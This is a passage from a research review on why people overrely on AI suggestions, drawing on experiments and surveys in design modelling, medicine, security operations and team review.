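There are two main accounts of why people accept wrong suggestions. One is that they automatically take a shortcut by thinking fast and intuitively, so the suggestion feels like an answer and they never start a slower analysis. On this view, overreliance is normal unless something interrupts it, such as a system that makes people answer before they see the AI's suggestion.

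In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, not necessarily consciously, and skip the check when it doesn't seem worthwhile. Earlier experiments had found that explanations from an AI rarely reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that reading those explanations had usually taken about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read them.

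Five studies with 731 online participants tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could catch the error.

People accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones when they saw only the suggested exit. Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected an improvement. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, probably because people had to trace each word on the maze. In a small exploratory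 test, the highlighted route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones. They were paid one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The table compares these results with what the simplest form of each account predicts.

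| Change | Automatic shortcut | Cost-benefit | Result in the largest mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become easier to see | Little change, because people aren't checking | Less overreliance | Less overreliance |
| A correct answer pays more | Little change | Less overreliance | Less overreliance |
| The AI adds an explanation that is hard to follow | More overreliance, because any explanation builds trust | Little change | No clear change |

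The cost-benefit account does better here, but the maze task suits it. Participants were crowdworkers, paid a flat fee of about $4 for 20 minutes except in the bonus study, and every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. The hospital draft has no such visible sign that the joint clinics are missing. Skitka's students are also hard to explain on this account, because looking at a gauge seems to take almost no effort, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. A defender could reply that the joystick needed constant attention and that the students gained little by being right. That may be true, but almost any result can be explained this way if the costs and benefits are estimated afterwards. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the costs themselves and registered most of their predictions in advance.

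The two accounts can both be right. A person may deliberately skip a check the first few times, find that nothing goes wrong, and then stop considering whether to check.

The cost-benefit account matches the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, but people act on their own impressions of these quantities. They may underestimate the error rate *p* after a run of good drafts, or doubt that they would recognise an error, which lowers their estimate of *d*. The checker always bears the effort *c*, even though the loss *L* may fall on somebody else.

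Workers mention all of these considerations when asked. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks. Many described careful checking. For instance, 125 people tested the output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 compared it with outside sources. But they also gave reasons for not thinking critically about the output, or for finding it difficult:

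- 83 trusted or relied on the AI for the task
- 72 had trouble improving the AI's response
- 58 had trouble inspecting it, for example because they didn't know the subject
- 55 considered the task trivial
- 44 lacked time
- 11 said that it wasn't part of their job

One sales representative with a daily quota said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Someone who wrote marketing pages left checking the output to another part of the team.

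Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically. Confidence in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, was associated with somewhat higher odds. General trust in generative AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task.

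This survey measures what people reported about their thinking and effort, not how many errors they caught. A person who never noticed skipping a check can't report it. High confidence in AI may be justified, since people probably trust it most on easy tasks that need little checking. Fewer than a fifth of the participants worked in computing or mathematical jobs, so the percentages are a poor guide to engineers or software designers. The reasons probably apply more widely, especially the difficulty of inspecting work in an unfamiliar subject.

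Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

### When experts resist, and when expertise protects

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it performs better than the person does, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. Because of this risk, Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped telling participants whether each answer was right once the main part of the maze task began.

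In one trial, doctors seem to have relied on an LLM too little rather than too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had access to an LLM with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which reviews the trial, reports that the 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Doctors with access would probably have done better by copying its answers, although some may have asked it poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did.

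This is compatible with the Pakistani trial. Overreliance and underreliance are both failures to tell good advice from bad, and the same person can make both mistakes. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues review suggest that people judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Teachers resisted AI recommendations that contradicted their beliefs about their students, and psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of suggestions that differed from their own opinion. Such scepticism protects experts from AI errors that they disagree with, but not from errors they would make themselves.

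Experience does help in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

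| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group got more than twice as many cases right as the inexperienced group, but still fewer than half. The groups differed little when the suggestion was correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not tell who was checking. The suggestions were invented for the experiment, and 12 errors in 40 is probably more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

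Clinicians did better with a more familiar kind of automation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably caught most of the others.

Doctors may also behave differently in real clinics than in experiments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM-based diagnosis have used written cases. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments by trying to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. They did little better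 than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment, because the researchers didn't plant errors to test them.

Expertise is harder to define in design review than in mammography. A radiologist who rates a mammogram is an expert in exactly what the AI is judging, but a software architect who reviews the hospital's booking system may be an expert only in class diagrams. That architect can reasonably be compared to the very experienced radiologists when checking for a badly structured class. The architect is closer to the inexperienced group when checking for a relation that leaves out joint clinics, because noticing the omission requires knowing how the hospital works.

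## How much checking designers and modellers do

Evidence from aviation and medicine can only suggest how carefully designers check an LLM's draft. The direct evidence comes from small studies in which people drew or judged design models, and from surveys and interviews about everyday work. In the small studies, people rejected many of an LLM's suggestions, and experts found many faults. In the surveys and interviews, most professionals wanted a person to review an LLM's output, but a few admitted they sometimes skip the review. None of the eight studies below counted how many wrong elements people accepted. They only weakly support the claim that specialists accept generated designs with minimal checking, but they don't refute it.

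### Which suggestions modellers keep

In *On the Utility of Domain Modeling Assistance with Large Language Models* (2024), Ben Chaaben, Burgueño and colleagues had 30 people in Montreal and Málaga draw class diagrams for a hotel, an online shop and a bank. Most were students, and a few were professors or industry experts. They used MAGDA, a drawing program that gets suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT.

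Suppose a modeller has drawn three classes: Hospital, Staff and Doctor. MAGDA prompts GPT-3 several times for related concepts, using these names and examples from unrelated diagrams, and displays the most frequent answers. The modeller can accept a suggestion, which adds it to the diagram, or ignore it.

Each participant drew one diagram with suggestions appearing automatically and one with suggestions on request. For the remaining diagram, they saw suggestions only after finishing their own version, so that version also served as the unaided baseline.

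| When suggestions appeared | Average time | Suggestions accepted | Share of the final diagram that came from suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, during drawing | 8 min 7 s | 33% | 56% |
| On request, during drawing | 8 min 29 s | 21% | 33% |
| Only after the person had finished | 13 min 26 s | 11% | 8% |
| Never (the person's own version) | 10 min 23 s | – | – |

The average time was 18% to 22% lower with help during drawing. The paper's introduction calls this saving significant, but it was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

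People who saw automatic suggestions rejected two-thirds of them, but 56% of the elements in their final diagrams still came from GPT-3 because it offered so many. In a diagram of 25 elements, for example, 14 would come from GPT-3, and the modeller would have seen about 42 suggestions and rejected 28. That modeller might seem selective even though GPT-3 supplied most of the design.

The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether people rejected the right suggestions. If 10 of those 42 suggestions were wrong, a modeller who accepted 14 correct ones would have the same acceptance rate as one who accepted 8 correct and 6 wrong ones. Ben Chaaben and colleagues didn't count how many wrong suggestions people accepted. A current LLM would probably make better suggestions than GPT-3, so a higher acceptance rate today wouldn't necessarily mean that people had become less careful.

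Timing made a clearer difference. Participants accepted a third of the automatic suggestions but only one in nine of those that came at the end, a statistically significant gap. People may judge suggestions more critically once they have worked out their own answer. A simpler explanation is that a finished diagram has fewer gaps to fill. Participants also rated the late suggestions as less correct and less complete, so they may have had good reason to reject more of them. On average they spent about three minutes on the late suggestions, including any waiting.

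In the last task, participants chose both the subject and the kind of help. Of the 30, 22 started with automatic suggestions, and 17 later switched from these to suggestions on request. Nobody switched back. Participants seem to have taken more control as their designs became more complete, though Ben Chaaben and colleagues suggest that automatic suggestions also become less relevant by then.

Modellers who accept suggestions without much thought should produce more similar diagrams, so the researchers measured the overlap between each pair of diagrams, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. They counted synonyms such as "supplier" and "seller" as the same element. For the hotel, the average overlap rose from 0.38 without help to 0.49 with automatic suggestions and 0.55 with suggestions on request. For the shop it barely rose, from 0.44 to 0.48. For the bank it stayed about the same with automatic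 suggestions and fell from 0.65 to 0.50 with suggestions on request. The researchers concluded that these differences were too small to show a loss of variety. Greater overlap wouldn't prove carelessness, because if two modellers both accept a Payment class they had forgotten, their diagrams become more alike and also better.

### Choosing between human and LLM diagrams

A survey in *Conversational Process Modeling* (Klievtsova, Benzin and colleagues, 2023) seems to show that people prefer process diagrams made by an LLM to those made by a person. Forty students and professionals read descriptions of five processes and chose the diagram that best matched each one. The options always included a human-made reference diagram, and the others came from GPT-3 or GPT-4. Participants chose an LLM's diagram in 69% of responses and the reference in 19%.

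The preference may be much weaker than these figures suggest. Each question offered two to five diagrams, one of which was the human-made reference and the rest LLM-generated. Someone choosing at random would pick an LLM's diagram between 50% and 80% of the time. About 78% of the responses that chose a diagram chose an LLM's, which is within that range. The researchers tested their results against the assumption that 80% of responses would favour the reference, rather than against random choice. Rejecting that assumption shows that people didn't strongly favour the reference, but it doesn't show that they favoured the LLMs' diagrams.

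The survey also can't show people accepting errors, because the researchers had already judged every option to be correct. But when Klievtsova and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 21 other process descriptions, only 43% of its diagrams were correct on average.

They noticed that the LLMs kept to the level of detail in the text, whereas people "read between the lines" and added steps. This matters for review because keeping close to the text is an advantage when a survey asks which diagram best matches a description. An analyst at the hospital who knows about joint clinics might add a step for finding a second doctor. Readers who have only the description might mark this diagram down, even if they check carefully, because the description is incomplete and doesn't mention that step.

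### What experts find when asked to look

Experts can be hard to please. Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot*, gave five process modellers from one organisation two weeks to try KICoPro, a chat program that draws and revises BPMN diagrams. The researchers don't name the LLM behind it. In a discussion lasting about three hours, the modellers reported several kinds of fault:

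- Long descriptions tended to produce diagrams that covered only part of the process.
- A request to change one part of a diagram could also alter other parts.
- Some diagrams broke the rules of BPMN or the organisation's own rules for labels.
- When a description was ambiguous, the program filled the gap with an assumption instead of asking a question.

In questionnaires afterwards, the modellers gave the program 67.2 out of 100 for usability, close to the benchmark of 68 for chatbots. Their average trust score was 48.8%, below the 60% that the researchers treat as acceptable. The lowest score on the trust questionnaire, 1.8 out of 5, was for whether they could rely on the output to be correct. They still tended to think that the program did better than an inexperienced person would.

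This is good evidence that these five people looked closely at what they got. But five is a very small group, and two of them worked with BPMN less than one day a week. KICoPro was also a prototype with known gaps, such as missing support for some BPMN symbols, and they might have been less suspicious of a more polished product.

Another test of expert review used OntoExtend, a system that extends ontologies. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, much like a domain model but written so that software can reason with it. Engineers often specify an ontology through competency questions, which the finished ontology must answer. For the hospital, one such question might be "Which doctors took part in this appointment?"

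In *OntoExtend*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) removed classes from existing ontologies, wrote 39 competency questions about the missing parts, and had o1-preview and GPT-5 fill the gaps. Twenty of the questions concerned a European project on reusing materials, and 19 manufacturing at the engineering company Bosch. Automated tools found almost no syntax errors and no serious modelling mistakes. Two engineers confirmed that the extended ontologies could answer all 39 questions.

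Six ontology engineers then judged the results, three for each set. The Bosch additions scored above 4.9 out of 5 for correctness and about 4.5 for completeness, while those for the European project scored about 3.7 and 3.0. A completeness score of 3 meant an engineer would have to change roughly 11% to 25% of an addition before using it. The engineers found new classes with no link to the rest of the ontology, rules with the wrong meaning, second definitions of existing classes, and some syntax errors that the tools had missed.

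Lippolis and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to how the questions were written. Domain experts and ontology engineers wrote the Bosch questions together and settled the main modelling choices beforehand. The European project's questions were written mostly by domain experts, who "left many of the modelling decisions to the tool". This explanation concerns how the questions were written, not how carefully anybody reviewed the answers. But leaving decisions open does make review harder, because the LLM then makes them and a reviewer has to notice each one. The default multiplicity in the hospital draft is a small example.

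Lippolis and colleagues expect OntoExtend to let domain experts extend ontologies with less help from ontology engineers, but it was ontology engineers who found the faults. Similarly, the modellers who tried KICoPro were concerned that people without modelling skills can't easily spot errors and so need better output than experts do.

Both groups of experts were looking for faults because researchers had asked for their opinion. An engineer working to a deadline on an ontology may look less closely. These studies show that specialists can find serious problems in generated designs, but not how often they look for them in ordinary work.

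### Developers who ask ChatGPT about a design

Records of real conversations come closer to ordinary work. In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers shared between May 2023 and January 2025 on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. The conversations covered 376 design tasks, such as planning a database's structure or deciding how two programs should exchange data.

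Half of the tasks took five or fewer rounds of question and answer, and the longest took 68. Questions about a system's overall architecture took a median of 11 rounds, and none ended after a single answer. Questions about design patterns, which are standard solutions to common programming problems, took a median of two, and almost half ended after one answer.

The length of a conversation is not a reliable measure of how carefully a developer checked the AI's answers. One developer may need 11 rounds just to explain how the system works. Another may get a single answer and then spend an hour testing it outside the conversation. Developers also chose which conversations to share, so the collection may contain less careless use than usual.

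In 52 of the 376 tasks (14%), the developer started by asking ChatGPT to check a design, which reverses the usual roles. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 65 practitioners. Nineteen said they use LLMs to check designs, and 22 named early detection of design flaws as a benefit. One respondent described uploading a design and getting feedback "until there are no evident logical inconsistencies".

This habit can catch real errors. It becomes risky if the designer assumes the draft is correct because the LLM finds no problems, which can lead to errors of omission. An LLM that has only the hospital's one-sentence description could find every logical inconsistency in the draft and still miss the joint clinics. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether developers kept checking after ChatGPT found no more problems.

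### What professionals say about their own checking

Surveys cover more people and more ordinary work, but they record what people say they do. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues found in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) that most of 119 software practitioners would not be comfortable using an LLM's code in a live product without human review. A minority would be comfortable, and a smaller group would be comfortable only for tasks that aren't critical.

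Roughly half of the same people said they often or very often turned to LLMs before documentation or discussions with colleagues, though senior staff did so less. A clear majority said they often relied on an LLM for their tasks instead of dealing with coworkers or meetings. In written answers, 19 people described an LLM as their preferred source of help, including one who would wait for it to come back if it were unavailable.

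Asking an LLM before a colleague isn't overreliance in itself, and it may save the colleague's time, but it removes an informal check. For example, an analyst who asks a colleague how to model appointments might hear about joint clinics long before any formal review. If the analyst asks an LLM instead, they might never learn about joint clinics, even if they review its answer carefully.

The survey's tick-box answers may exaggerate how attached people are to LLMs. For most questions about compulsive use, such as feeling restless without an LLM, more than half the respondents answered "often" or "very often". But when asked to describe a day without one, 35 said it would make little or no difference, and very few mentioned any emotional reaction. If people overstated their restlessness, they may also have overstated how often they bypass colleagues.

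Requirements engineers report similar caution. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey run between November 2024 and March 2025, which about 130 people started and 57 finished. Two-thirds of respondents had used generative AI to write or model requirements. Asked to pick up to three threats or limitations, respondents most often chose invented content and over-reliance. Those who commented on their experience also mentioned incorrect solutions, unsuitable modelling suggestions and doubtful acceptance criteria (the tests that decide whether a requirement has been met).

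Hess and colleagues conclude that such faults require thorough proofreading. Respondents who complained about a wrong solution had clearly caught at least one. But those who named over-reliance as a threat may have been thinking of their colleagues rather than themselves. In the survey, 39% of respondents had used generative AI in validation or quality assurance, so some of the checking now involves an LLM.

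In Wang and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 65 practitioners complained about code that wouldn't run or needed manual changes. Software designers can find many of these faults by running the code, even if they haven't read it. People who draw class diagrams can't find a wrong relation this way, so a habit of testing code doesn't necessarily carry over to checking diagrams. In the same survey, 32 practitioners complained that answers were too long, which makes any kind of checking more work.

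The most direct admissions come from computer security. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. A few said that they don't always verify an LLM's output. The researchers don't give an exact number. They grouped the human causes of over-reliance that participants described under seven headings:

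- lack of expertise, because less experienced analysts trust suggestions more
- familiarity, because constant use weakens the ability to check independently
- normalisation, a gradual drift towards accepting output uncritically
- time pressure and heavy workloads
- burnout and fatigue
- convincing presentation, because a wrong explanation can still sound logical
- a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision

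One manager described how people come to skip reviews. They use an LLM successfully in private life, then at work, until one day "they skip the review, because it's easier", and then they keep skipping it. This fits the idea that people first choose to skip a check and later stop considering it, but the manager was describing a danger for teams in general rather than admitting to skipping reviews.

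Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. But the interviewers had listed it among five risks, so the rating doesn't show that participants would have thought of it first. Most participants insisted that a person should verify an LLM's output before anyone acts on it, and some described a rule that two people must approve a new response procedure.

Unlike designers, security analysts work through large numbers of alerts, many of them false, and may have minutes to decide whether an attack is under way. Fatigue and time pressure probably affect them more than they affect an architect with a week to review a plan. Familiarity and convincing explanations are more likely to affect both groups.

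### How strong the case is

None of the studies here gave working designers drafts with known errors and counted how many they missed, which would be a good way to support the claim that specialists accept generated designs with minimal checking. Ben Chaaben and colleagues observed people building designs, but most were students and the LLM was GPT-3. Klievtsova and colleagues' participants included professionals, but they chose between finished diagrams that were all correct. The evaluations of KICoPro and OntoExtend used specialists whose task was to criticise. The only evidence on specialists' routine checking that isn't self-reported comes from the GitHub conversations, which don't show what developers did after closing the chat.

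Designers may check less in practice than these studies suggest. People tend to be more careful when researchers are watching, and Hess and colleagues warn that respondents may overstate how closely they follow recommended practice. These biases mostly make review look more thorough than it is, but this evidence doesn't show by how much. The Pakistani trial makes the concern more plausible, although its participants were diagnosing patients, not reviewing designs.

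## What AI-generated drafts do to group review

A weak check by one designer matters less if other people also review the design. In the hospital example, a peer review and a stakeholder workshop follow the analyst's own check, and either could catch what the analyst missed. These reviews add more protection when the reviewers bring their own knowledge and judgement. Reviewers who all start from the same finished-looking draft may bring less of both.

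### Errors found and understanding shared

Group work on a design has two products: a list of errors, and a shared understanding of the design and the reasons for it.

Both come from combining knowledge that no single person has. At the hospital workshop, the clinical staff need two doctors at a joint clinic, while the finance officer wants one named doctor for billing. Suppose the analyst suggests allowing several doctors per appointment and marking one as responsible. Nobody had thought of this before the meeting. The corrected diagram shows the solution but not the reasons for it. If a programmer wants to simplify the relation a year later, anyone who attended the meeting can explain what would go wrong.

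An LLM might have included the same relation in its first draft. The diagram would then be correct, and the workshop might approve it within a minute, but the finance officer would never learn why it looks that way.

Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, use the term "cognitive debt" for this kind of loss, in which people gradually stop understanding a system because they accept AI-assisted decisions without thinking them through. Their paper reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference in July 2026. Several participants had AI write up their architecture decisions, though the group thought people should still make the decisions. A written reason used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about a choice, but an LLM can write a plausible reason for a choice nobody considered. The discussion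 shows that experienced people worry about this, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

Shared understanding also means agreeing on what words mean. *Cross-Organizational SysML Model Integration* (Li, Brix and Husung, 2026) surveyed 29 people about combining SysML design models from different companies. On average, respondents rated conflicts over names and meanings as the most serious of eight possible problems, although about half of them rarely or never combined models in this way. At the hospital, "clinic" might mean a building to the estates department and a Tuesday-morning session to a consultant. If the draft has one box labelled Clinic, both can approve it without noticing that they disagree. In the survey, 83% wanted a person to verify whatever AI contributed, but one person checking alone could easily miss this conflict.

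### Whether reviewers need to meet

Software engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether review meetings are worth holding. In a traditional software inspection, reviewers read a document separately and then meet to go through it together. A 1993 study by Lawrence Votta of AT&T covered 20 design inspections. On average, reviewers first found about 5% of the errors at the meeting, according to *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995).

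In a later study of more than 100 code inspections at AT&T, an average of 33% of the errors were first found at the meeting. Reviewers found nothing new at many of the meetings, while at some the share was as high as 80%. McCarthy and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference, but they learned that developers prepared in different ways. Some looked for errors while reading alone and used the meeting to report them. Others read only to get to know the code and looked for errors at the meeting. Where the field notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30% of the errors first found at meetings came up during or just after a visible discussion. People may have found many of the others because they were looking at the code a second time.

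Controlled experiments gave more reason to doubt the value of review meetings. In *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), Johnson and Tjahjono compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. The reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more errors, but they produced fewer false positives (reported errors that weren't errors), and participants preferred them. Porter had separately run an experiment that replaced the meeting with a second round of individual reading. When he and Johnson compared their data in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997), they found "many striking similarities".

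These studies measured errors and costs but not how well the reviewers understood the design afterwards. A team could therefore cancel its meetings and find just as many errors, but lose its shared understanding of the design. A friendly workshop can also end with everybody understanding and supporting a design that is wrong.

The results also apply better to peer review than to the hospital workshop. Software reviewers can all read the code, so each can find errors alone. A nurse who can't read multiplicities probably won't find the wrong relation by studying the diagram at home, even if she knows the joint clinics well.

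### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Reading separately works well because different people miss different errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors in a design. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose the draft gives both reviewers the same blind spot for half of the errors, so that whenever one misses such an error, the other does too. Together they miss 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 16% = 28% of all errors. The table extends the calculation to larger groups. All the numbers are illustrative.

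| Reviewers | Errors that everyone misses, if independent | Errors that everyone misses, with a shared blind spot on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 20.5% |

With the shared blind spot, the figure never falls below 20%, however many reviewers join. A manager would have trouble noticing this, because each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors when tested alone. The same arithmetic applies if one of the reviewers is another LLM.

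Reviewers have always read the same draft, so shared blind spots aren't new, but an LLM could make them larger. The analyst who used to work out the design is now another reader of it. When a colleague asks "why only one doctor?", the analyst may not have chosen that number. Both may have first seen it on the finished diagram, and both may find it reasonable.

### Pairs in the simulated cockpit

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

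The experiment used the same kind of simulated flight as the test of individual students described earlier. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The average for individuals and pairs combined was 1.85 of the six unannounced events missed and 3.25 of the six wrong instructions followed.

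If the two students in each pair had checked independently, pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions. This assumes that each student had a 54% chance of following a wrong instruction (3.25 out of 6) and that either could stop the pair from following it. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the gap between 3.25 and 1.8 should have been easy to detect.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three, asked to spot brief flashes on a screen, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The multiplication problems may also have kept the co-pilots too busy to help much, which would make the result less surprising, though reviewers in real organisations have other work too.

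Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

The experiment is good evidence that having a second person check doesn't automatically help. But pressing a button when a gauge turns red is very different from discussing a design for two hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about two people who have time to talk about what they see.

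### How pairs design with an LLM

For *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), Jackson, Cha and colleagues recorded this kind of discussion. They asked 18 pairs of software professionals, with an average of 11 years' experience, to design a phone app for finding bicycle parking on a university campus. Each pair had up to 90 minutes and a requirements document with six main features. The partners worked over video calls and could use a chat program running GPT-3.5 as much or as little as they liked. The sessions took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so the LLM was much weaker than current ones.

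The pairs gave the LLM four different roles:

- Two pairs gave it no role. A member of one doubted that explaining the problem to it would be quicker than solving it.
- Five used it as a source of information, for instance about Google Maps, and produced the whole design themselves.
- Eight had it generate parts of the design, such as a data model, and usually changed what they got.
- Three had it produce the entire design document through a long series of requests.

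Of the 16 pairs that used the LLM, ten mainly shared one chat. One partner typed, often with the screen visible to the other, and the two discussed the answers. The other six pairs used separate chats while working together, and five of these also worked separately on different pieces for part of the session.

When partners used separate chats, the chats sometimes came to contain different information and produced designs that no longer fit together, a problem Jackson and colleagues call context drift. In one pair, both partners asked for a complete design in similar words. When they saw the two versions diverging, they agreed that only one of them would type.

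Sharing a chat helps two people understand the same design, but it also means they both react to the same first answer. Separate chats give them a second answer for comparison, though reconciling the two takes extra work. One pair entered similar requests in both chats to get different answers. Even then, two answers from the same LLM can contain the same error.

The LLM's first answer often became the starting point for the design. This saved time, but Jackson and colleagues concluded that it also anchored the design early and cut short the search for other options. Only three pairs looked for alternatives: the pair with similar requests, one that entered the same request again, and one that cleared the chat and started over. Three pairs also asked the LLM to make a decision for them. One wanted a well-supported, easily learned framework for building the app and adopted the one it recommended.

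The study had no comparison group without access to an LLM. People also settle on their own first ideas, so the study can't show how much of the anchoring came from the LLM.

The recordings also show a lot of careful checking. Most participants compared the LLM's answers with the requirements, their existing design, or what they expected. One pair noticed that a generated interface had no place for a photo and added one. Another removed features that the requirements didn't mention, and a third kept only three of ten suggested quality requirements. A fourth redrew a generated sequence diagram by hand and found mistakes in it. One pair made its own data model before asking the LLM for one, so it could compare the two.

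Less experienced people were careful too. In four pairs, both partners had less than three years' experience. Three of these pairs used the LLM for the design, and Jackson and colleagues found that they examined its answers just as the experienced participants did. They contrast this with studies of programming, where novices have accepted an LLM's output blindly. They suggest that the small sample may explain the difference, or that people may be more sceptical of an LLM about design than about code.

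Having a partner may have helped as well. One participant thought that ChatGPT, used alone, would have "gone astray based on the wrong assumptions I might have". This is the danger of false confirmation described earlier, and a partner with different assumptions is a good defence against it. The LLM's answers also started useful conversations. While discussing one answer, a pair realised that it could reuse Google Maps instead of rebuilding its functions. A generated draft can therefore add to shared understanding if people argue about it.

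Jackson and colleagues didn't score the designs or plant any errors, so the pairs may have checked carefully and still missed a lot. Participants also knew that researchers were recording them. The study used an app for parking bicycles, which almost any software professional can judge, whereas few know how a particular hospital runs its clinics.

### One person with AI compared with a team

A second designer is expensive, so a firm has reason to assign fewer people if one person with an LLM can do as well as a team. The best-known evidence that one person can do so comes from an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, which Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) first reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The figures here are from the later journal version, which covers 791 employees.

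Between May and July 2024, these employees spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a team of two, with or without a program running on GPT-4. Every team had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

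The table shows the difference in average quality, in standard deviations, between each set of proposals and those written by unaided individuals. It also shows how many proposals reached the top tenth of all submissions, calculated from the reported differences.

| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with unaided individuals | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
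| Team without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Team with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal from a team without AI would beat about 60% of those from individuals without AI, and a typical proposal from an individual with AI would beat about 64%. On average quality, one person with AI matched a team without it, and adding a teammate to a person with AI made almost no difference. Teams with AI were more likely to produce an exceptional proposal, though their lead over individuals with AI fell just short of statistical significance.

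AI also changed the kind of ideas people proposed. Without it, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it, the two groups proposed a similar mix. Proposals from teams without AI tended to lean clearly one way or the other, perhaps because one partner dominated, while those from teams with AI were more balanced. An LLM may therefore give the quieter partner's view more weight. Ethan Mollick reports in a blog post, also called *The Cybernetic Teammate*, that groups with AI also took 12% to 16% less time than those without.

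One part of the experiment comes closer to measuring review. Each person or team produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Teams without AI chose the idea that judges rated highest about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random pick. The journal article suggests that LLMs may flatter people's ideas, or that people know an idea less well if they didn't develop it alone. The AI groups' chosen ideas were still better on average, because the ideas they chose from were better. But the result suggests that AI didn't improve people's judgement of their ideas, and may have made it worse.

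A firm that replaced its teams because of this evidence would be applying a result about writing proposals to the task of checking them. The judges rated early ideas, not detailed designs whose errors would appear later. Their ratings also served as an independent review, which a firm would still have to arrange.

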